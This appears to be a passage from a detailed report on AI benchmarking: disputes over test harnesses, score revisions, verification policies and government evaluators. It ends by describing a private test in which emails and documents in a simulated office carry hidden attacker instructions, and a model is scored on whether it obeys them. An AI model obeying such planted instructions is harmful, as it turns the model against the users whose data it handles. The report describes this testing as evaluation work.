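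Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 to find out whether AI benchmarks play the same role. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. The interviewees included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. All had either used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them.

The researchers mostly considered public benchmarks a suitable measure of progress. People in product and policy jobs also used them to compare models, but often found them inadequate for a final decision. A low score could rule a model out, but a high score didn't guarantee that anyone would use it. Many organisations therefore wrote their own tests or evaluated models in other ways.

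A bus company choosing a model for its helpline might start with ten and reject the six that scored below 70% on a public test of reading timetables. It would then give the other four 200 questions from its own passengers, and might well choose the one with the lowest public score of the four. For a developer, this makes clearing the threshold on a well-known test more important than coming first.

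Hardy and colleagues explain the interviews with a theory that people adopt a new technology only if they expect it to be useful and easy to use, see that others approve of it, and have the equipment and support to use it. They conclude that benchmarks meet most of these conditions but are not useful enough, because test tasks differ too much from the work buyers have in mind.

The interview sample was small, and some participants had recommended others, so the interviews can't show how common any of these habits were. They also describe the market in 2024, before more than a quarter of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements came out. The shift towards tests of agents suggests that developers thought buyers wanted evidence closer to real work, but it is only indirect evidence of what buyers did.

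For some buyers, newer tests may have narrowed the gap that the interviewees described. A software company that works in Python can learn more from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports, than from a mathematics competition. But those reports all come from 12 public projects, whose code a model may have seen in training. A company with millions of lines of private code in another language would still need to test the model on its own bugs.

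## Who runs the test and under what settings

A buyer who compares two published scores assumes that both models took the test under the same conditions. But one developer may have let its model reason for longer, given it extra tools or reported the best of several attempts, and the table in a release announcement seldom has room to explain this. ARC Prize said it announced a programme for verifying scores because nobody could compare companies' self-reported ARC-AGI results. The companies were using these results to launch products and raise money, but they had chosen different puzzles and prompted their models differently.

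Governments now test some models, but most published scores come from the developer, the benchmark's maintainer or an outside organisation that tests many models.

### Scores from the developer

A developer can test its model before anyone else has access and knows which settings suit the model best, but it also has the most to gain from a high score. Its figures can also change after publication, as they did when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a journalist at Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found five changed figures. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it states something false as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Scores for rival models changed too. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from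 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up, so not every change favoured OpenAI.

OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, harness and run. That could explain small changes, but hardly a drop of nearly ten points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, criticized the practice as "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test under different conditions until the number improves. They found that Astra's system card, which might have settled the matter, didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

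OpenAI reported Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists and as 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize had tested the model at several levels of reasoning effort and obtained 98.6% at the "max" level and 99.9% at the lower "high" level, so OpenAI probably switched to the better result. Both scores were genuine, but choosing the best of several runs tends to favour one that scored higher by luck.

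### Scores from outside testers

An outside tester can apply the same rules to every model. Epoch AI, for example, ran Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath with its own standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%.

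The firm Artificial Analysis combines results from several benchmarks into a single index, which makes it harder for a company to draw attention to only its best score. The Next Web reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The next day, the firm released a new version of the index with harder tasks and more private questions.

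Outside testers can also set tasks that no developer chose. Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Two of the six were at the top of its composite index.

But outside testers still have to make choices that affect the scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, describes an awkward choice they faced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models, and Fable 5 refused such questions when testers sent them through Anthropic's API (the interface through which programs use a model). Testers could then count the refusal as a failure or send the question to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

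Artificial Analysis accepted answers from the weaker model, Opus 4.8, on about 8% of the tasks in its index. The testing firm Vals AI published Fable 5's results with and without Opus 4.8's help. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% with help to 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

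The higher GPQA score measures the performance customers get with the fallback turned on, and the lower score measures what they get without it. Neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows. A tester that published only one score could mislead readers who wanted to know something that score doesn't measure, even if it reported every answer correctly.

### How ARC Prize verifies a score

A maintainer that runs its own test can keep the questions hidden and fix the procedure. ARC Prize Verified is the foundation's programme for doing this. For a commercial model, the policy that ARC Prize publishes works roughly as follows:

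1. The foundation chooses the model. The provider's API must earn more than $10 million a month, on the reasoning that a company with that many customers is under pressure to build a model that works well in general.
2. The provider agrees not to keep any of the test data.
3. Staff write a public configuration file with the model's name, its level of reasoning effort and its token limits. Models get no extra tools by default. Web search in particular stays off, because a search could leak the hidden tasks.
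4. The staff run the model once at each level they have chosen. A run may cost no more than $10,000.
5. They work out the cost from the provider's public prices.
6. They publish the result. If they tested the model before its release, they have 30 days from the release. If it was already public, they have 30 days from the end of the test.

The deadline prevents a company from delaying a bad result for a model it already sells. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation also publishes replays so outsiders can see how a model played.

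Board members and staff must disclose any shares they hold in a company whose models the foundation tests, and any advisory role or past or future job there. Anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about testing that company's models or publishing the results. A panel of three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, reviews the policy and the general method. It doesn't review each result, so it would be more likely to notice a flaw in the rules than an error in a particular score.

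Developers that don't qualify can post their results on a community leaderboard, but the foundation doesn't verify most of these results. It selects a few exceptional open-source entries for a full test and reimburses up to $2,500 of the cost. Small companies with closed models therefore have little chance of getting a verified score, even if their models are very good.

The rule of one run per setting saves money but makes small differences hard to interpret. If chance typically moves a model's score by 3 points between runs, the difference between two equally good models will typically vary by √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so a 4-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging four runs of each model would halve that variation to 2.1 points. It would also quadruple the cost, and a single run of GPT-6 Astra cost the foundation up to $48,090 at list prices.

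That figure is far above the $10,000 limit. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a run of Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $10,000 in June 2026. Three months later, all eight of Astra's runs at the four highest levels of reasoning effort cost at least $17,332. The policy still says that no run can exceed $10,000, and the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still say that the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than that to run.

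The exception was reasonable, because the leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong and a strict cap would have made Astra look much worse at the games than it was. But if the foundation lifts the cap for some models and not others, the models are no longer tested under the same conditions. The foundation should at least publish the limit it now applies.

### When the provider keeps the questions

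The ban on keeping data seems to have been harder to relax. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let the company store prompts and outputs for 30 days, so a normal run would have left a copy of the hidden tasks with one of the companies being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests but promised to post results if it found a way to test the model without handing over the questions.

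ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to late November 2026, lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but has no score for it on ARC-AGI-3. In July, The Decoder reported ARC Prize's statement that Anthropic's "Fable-class" models scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, which gives a rough idea of how Fable 5 would have done.

For a time, one of the strongest models available had no verified score on a test that the foundation wanted everyone to use. The foundation could have made an exception, but Anthropic would then have had access to tasks that its rivals had agreed not to keep. Even if Anthropic had never looked at them, outsiders would have had less reason to trust its later scores.

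### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harness

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a record at the time. OpenAI thought this was implausibly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, so it examined how the official harness worked.

A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a long series of requests. In each one, the harness shows it the screen, and the model reasons about what to do and replies with a move. The official harness then deleted the reasoning, so the model often had to work out the game again. For example, if it had just worked out that touching a blue square opens a door, the next request would include its past moves and any brief notes it had written, but not the reasoning behind them.

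The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Zeng and colleagues explain that each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096 cells. At one character per cell, only about 42 screens would fit, so the model could no longer see the start of a long game.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning between moves, and when the conversation grew too long, it summarised the model's history (which it calls compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argued that testing without these settings gives little information about what users get, because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its own products.

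Headlines compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. That comparison was unsound because Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's verified score came from the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the new settings had raised both scores by the same proportion, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, which is below Opus 5. This estimate is crude, but it is enough to show that OpenAI's experiment didn't put Sol in the lead. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with more testing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation ran the model at only one level of reasoning effort because the testing window was short.

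ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says the harness may have connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the harness treated the two companies differently.

Chollet conceded much of OpenAI's point. He objects to a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said that allowing each company its own settings creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

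Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, shows why he draws the line there. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored about 99% on the public games. Opus 4.8's verified score was only 1.5%, but that was on the semi-private games. When a game scored below 80, Schema also reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result. Schema is impressive engineering, and much of the credit for its score belongs to the people who designed it.

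### Two official scores for one model

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published both sets of results. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI had wanted.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
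|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

More reasoning raised scores a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the adapter. The Next Web notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. More effort also made the runs cheaper, because the model finished games in fewer moves. The adapter scores don't rise steadily with effort, which suggests that they vary by a point or so by chance and that the 99.9% was partly luck.

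Many news stories then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a large improvement in two months.

The foundation's summary makes the mistake easy to repeat. The foundation promises in its policy to label the harness for every result, but the table in *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 without naming a harness.

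By December, the choice of harness decided which company was ahead. Faisal gives most of the scores below. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the foundation's unlabelled column, but it is almost certainly an adapter result because Fable 5.2's standard score was much lower.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
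| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic leads by 10.9 points in one column and OpenAI by 2.3 in the other. The adapter scores are the relevant ones for a customer who plans to use a company's interface with its recommended settings. OpenAI's case is strong here because the settings are ordinary features that any developer can turn on. On these scores, all three models are close to the top of the scale, and a buyer has little reason to prefer one.

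The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models under the same restriction, and their scores still differ clearly. But the scores may partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself, so the restriction can hurt some models more than others. That skill matters less if a model's normal interface retains everything. Publishing both scores is the best solution, provided that people compare models only on the same type of score.

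### Money from the companies under test

Those eight runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $226,000 at list prices. A small non-profit can't easily pay that for every new model, and the companies that make the models are obvious donors. Five AI labs became the first outside organisations to fund the foundation when they gave money to develop ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also accepts free model access and computing.

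The foundation says that it names all its donors and gives them no access to hidden tasks and no influence over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. It also says it will not edit or delay a result at a sponsor's request. These are sensible rules, and the foundation seems to take them seriously, since it published an unflattering standard score next to OpenAI's 99.9%. But the rules can't remove its interest in staying on good terms with the labs.

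OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which its competitors did not have. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding only after this announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written the problems said they hadn't known about it.

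Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in January 2025 for not being more open, saying the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was withholding a separate set from OpenAI to check the results. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

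In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to customers and got about 10%. The released model was different from the one in the December announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had changed, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated.

A separate set of problems can reveal training on the shared ones, as ARC Prize's comparison of public and hidden scores can, but a small set can detect only a large effect. With 50 problems and a true success rate of 40%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 7 percentage points. A separate set also can't reveal subtler uses of the shared problems, such as studying them to decide what kind of mathematics to train on next. Withholding the questions from the funder, as ARC Prize does, protects much better than a promise not to misuse them.

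### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A company can gain an advantage from access to a test without seeing any of the answers. Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a question, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better reply. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking, which companies often cite when they launch models. The site's operator, LMArena, let developers test unreleased models there.

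*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. A company could publish only its best version's score. If all 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, even if everyone voted honestly.

The study also found that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can learn from this data what users ask and which answers they like. In one experiment, training on it raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but a model judged the answers, and the gain might be smaller with human voters. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

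LMArena replied that the study contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said it had announced its policy on private testing a year earlier and that every developer was free to submit more models. It argued that a company wasn't treated unfairly just because another chose to run more tests. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public couldn't try.

The last point is reasonable for a single prototype, but readers need to know how many versions a company tried in order to interpret the best one's score. LMArena could publish that number without publishing the scores. Collecting new votes after a model's release would also remove the part of its lead that came from luck, but not any part that came from choosing the version voters liked best. The Llama 4 version that ranked near the top was an experimental one, which Meta described in its announcement as "optimized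 for conversationality", and it differed from the model that people could download.

ARC Prize tells companies in its policy not to use its tests to develop models, which should discourage repeated private testing. But its 30-day deadline for publishing an unreleased model's score starts only when the company releases the model. If a company tests a version and then abandons it, ARC Prize has no deadline.

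## Governments as testers and authors of testing guidance

A government can fund tests without money from AI companies, and it can offer those companies more than a small non-profit can in return for access to their models. Without passing laws, governments have used benchmarks in three ways: running them, writing guidance on how to run them, and using the results in purchasing. They have to choose a specific test only when they run one themselves, because guidance and purchasing agreements can leave the choice open.

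### The American test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In the United States, a small centre within NIST does this work. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" in federal use, and doesn't mean that the centre has started to measure superintelligence. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the renaming at NASA.

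In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, in five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
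| Software | PortBench | Private | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Private | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

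CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Technical problems spoiled GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, choosing the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so:

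chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 for ability, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed half the time, Opus 4.6 about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro performed as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek had picked the tests for its own report. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, so it couldn't choose ones that made the model look bad.

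Most of the public tests in the table were probably too easy to separate the models, which is a simpler explanation for the gaps than DeepSeek having trained on those tests. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had almost the same scores as V4 Pro on both tests, so training on public tests would explain the pattern only if both developers had done it. GPT-5.5 also led by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. V4 Pro did badly on harder tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, whether the tasks were public or private.

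### ARC-AGI in and out of the government's tests

ARC Prize had set out to make its test a policy standard, and CAISI's use of it is better evidence of success than anything on a company's model card. It also gave the test a good deal of influence over the result. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine. On that list it counted for a fifth of the total, as much as the three mathematics contests together. (The full calculation drew on 16 benchmarks, including older ones, so the exact share may have been smaller.)

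CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, drops ARC-AGI and with it the whole domain of abstract reasoning. It keeps the other eight tests and adds ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. CAISI gave no reason for dropping ARC-AGI. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI kept GPQA Diamond and the mathematics contests, on which every model in the July table scored above 90%.

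The change makes CAISI's conclusions harder to compare over time. CAISI found GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind, compared with eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The smaller gap may reflect Chinese progress, but it may also reflect CAISI's removal of a test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points.

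### What a government tester can do that others can't

Agreements with AI companies give CAISI unusual access. When it measured what GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview could do, it used versions without their system-level safeguards, which made refusals like Claude Fable 5's less of a problem. It ran the open-weight Chinese models on its own cloud servers, so their developers never received the private tasks.

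It still had to make choices that changed the scores. On the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 properly.

The British government tests models too, through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes ran ExploitBench and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

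The institutes warn that the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that gets through it might fail against a well-guarded company. Government testers also seem to have trouble reproducing scores, as other testers do. The institutes reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, in an assessment published the same month.

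The American CAISI runs its agent tests with Inspect, the British institute's free software library. Inspect may well be closer to becoming a shared government standard than any single benchmark.

### The centre's independence

Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI must assess foreign AI systems and help ensure American dominance of international standards. This dual role might be expected to make it biased against Chinese models. Publishing the scores, settings and margins of error lets outsiders check for such bias, and not all of CAISI's findings were unfavorable to Chinese models. For example, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

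Results for American models are less public. CAISI shares evaluation results confidentially with companies that have signed agreements, according to slides by NIST (2026). American models appear in the DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments only for comparison.

The US centre's position has also become less secure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could alter or bury inconvenient findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

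According to the same story, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking about this in August. The claim that it has stopped publishing is too sweeping, because *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that CAISI published an assessment of another Z.ai model on 17 September. Even so, a benchmark can hardly become a lasting government standard if the office that runs it changes its name, director and tests within a year.

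### NIST's programme of blind tests

On 27 July 2026, NIST launched another testing programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which looks more like its old speech and text-search contests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can submit models for NIST to test on unseen data. The first tests are for models that handle both images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and the use of video in public safety.

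Researchers can also contribute. If a genomics laboratory gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task based on it, NIST will run leading models on the task and send back a comparison of their results. That could help small academic groups, which often can't afford to run expensive models on the tests they write. A new test would also come with scores for well-known models, so it would need less publicity to be useful.

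NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, starting with only a few outside models and tasks. It warns that results from such a small set may not predict performance elsewhere, and that a published score is not a government endorsement. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away, whereas developers can't opt out when CAISI chooses to test their open-weight models.

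### What NIST asks of an evaluator

Most organisations will never send a model to NIST, but they may follow its instructions. NIST AI 800-2, the draft guide that CAISI released in January 2026, takes an evaluator through a test from start to finish. A bus company choosing a model for its helpline would follow it roughly like this:

1. State the purpose of the test and the ability to be measured. The company wants to choose between four models, and the ability is answering passengers' questions from a timetable.
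2. Choose benchmarks that serve the purpose, and write down what each one measures. A general reasoning test might be related to the job without measuring it directly.
3. Design the protocol, which means the prompts, tools, number of attempts at each question and scoring. The protocol should allow fair comparison, resemble real use and stay within budget. The company also has to decide how hard to work at getting the best out of each model.
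4. Write the code, run the test and keep track of the results.
5. Look for bugs. If the program marks "quarter to two" wrong because it expects 13:45, the company should find out now.
6. Analyse the results statistically and estimate their uncertainty.
7. Share the details, with results for single questions as well as the total. Publishing transcripts of the model's work is an emerging practice that the draft also covers.
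8. Claim only what the results support. The company can say that a model answered 82% of these questions correctly, but not that it understands public transport.

None of this requires a particular benchmark. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and admits that automated tests can't meet every objective. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. In July, an international group of AI institutes was still citing the draft.

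### Accuracy on one test and accuracy in general

Step 6 is harder than it looks, and NIST has devoted a separate publication to it, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). It distinguishes two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all possible questions of that kind.

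Suppose the bus company tests two models on 100 timetable questions, asking each question many times. Model A always answers the same 70 correctly, and model B always answers the same 76. B is better by exactly 6 points on this test, and repeating the questions won't change the difference.

But passengers will also ask questions that aren't on the test. Suppose B correctly answers 15 questions that A gets wrong, and A correctly answers 9 that B gets wrong. B leads by 6 points, and the models differ on 24% of the test. If the 100 questions are a random sample of what passengers ask, the standard error of B's lead is √((0.24 − 0.06²)/100), or 4.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 15.5 points. Because that interval includes zero, A might still be the better model for the helpline even though B scored higher on this test.

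CAISI itself seems to report the wider kind of margin. It says GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a standard error of 2.0 points, which matches the usual formula for a random sample of 489 tasks.

Keller and colleagues favour a method that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together, much as CAISI does when it ranks models. This method requires more assumptions than a simple average but usually gives a narrower margin of error. It can also reveal differences that an average hides. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one of word problems about a table of penguins and the other of questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each penguin problem fairly consistently across attempts but did much better on some problems than others. On the logic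 problems, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

The weak point of generalized accuracy is the idea of similar questions. Experts write benchmark questions and reviewers throw some out, so the questions are not a random sample of all possible ones. A tester can use the statistics to estimate how much the result might change with another hundred questions from the same source, but not to find out whether real passengers ask questions like that.

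### The international network's guidance

NIST's draft was influential abroad before it was finished. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which CAISI helped to found in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held a meeting on automated testing in San Diego in December 2025. In February, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) noted that the agreed practices reflected much of CAISI's own work. The network's *Best Practice*, published in July, gives fuller guidance and states that the members built on NIST AI 800-2 and adapted it for outside testers.

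One passage applies directly to the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harness. The network recommends that testers always judge different models' answers by the same rules, but says that whether the models should also get the same prompts and settings depends on the test's purpose. Testers should keep a prompt fixed if they want to know how well it works with different models, but if they want to know what a model can do, they should look for conditions that suit it, since a poor prompt reveals little about its ability. This supports ARC Prize's decision to publish two scores for GPT-6 Astra.

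The network also warns that automatic scoring may lead testers to favour abilities that a program can grade easily. It advises them to compare the automatic grades with human judgments on a sample of answers. This is sensible, but the guidance doesn't cover some of the hardest problems, such as how to write a new test or interpret the results. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including NIST's draft.

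### The Princeton objection

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's structure but objects to its focus on how often a model succeeds. It asks NIST to give equal attention to reliability, which it divides into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes such as a reworded request, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do.

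Two agents can each succeed in 70% of their attempts at 100 tasks but differ in reliability. One might always solve the same 70, so its owner can give the other 30 to a person. The other might have a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both try every task five times, the first will solve 70 of the tasks every time and the second only about 17 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168), so a company would have good reason to treat them differently.

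The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They acknowledge that these findings are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks. They also found that wrong answer keys badly distort some measures of reliability, because a model that is confident and right gets marked as overconfident.

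The objection is convincing for agents that act without supervision, but acting on it would make testing much more expensive. The researchers run every task five times. Five runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its highest reasoning effort would cost about $130,000 under the standard harness. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which is reasonable for comparing models in general. For a model that will issue refunds or delete files, the extra runs are probably worth the money.

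NIST has partly answered the objection in NIST AI 800-3, whose method separates inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. It has also moved further away from standard tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

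Some of this work may lead to formal standards. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST writes an early text, collects comments and then works with others to submit it to a standards body. By March 2026, NIST had published outlines for two drafts, one on testing AI systems and the other on documenting models and datasets.

### Test results in federal purchasing

Purchasing could give a benchmark more influence than guidance does, because a supplier that wants a contract can't ignore the buyer's test. CAISI has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. According to NIST, the agreement will support evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and use AI models.

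The agreement is a plan to test models before the government buys them. It is weak evidence that any particular benchmark decides a purchase, since CAISI could carry it out with public tests, private ones or security checks alone. An agency might reasonably care most about security. CAISI has a private test called HijackEval, in which a model works in a simulated office where some emails, calendar entries and documents contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The score is the share of cases in which the model obeys them. Baack and colleagues found no tests of this kind in companies' 2025 release announcements, so a government tester could give buyers information that those announcements lack.

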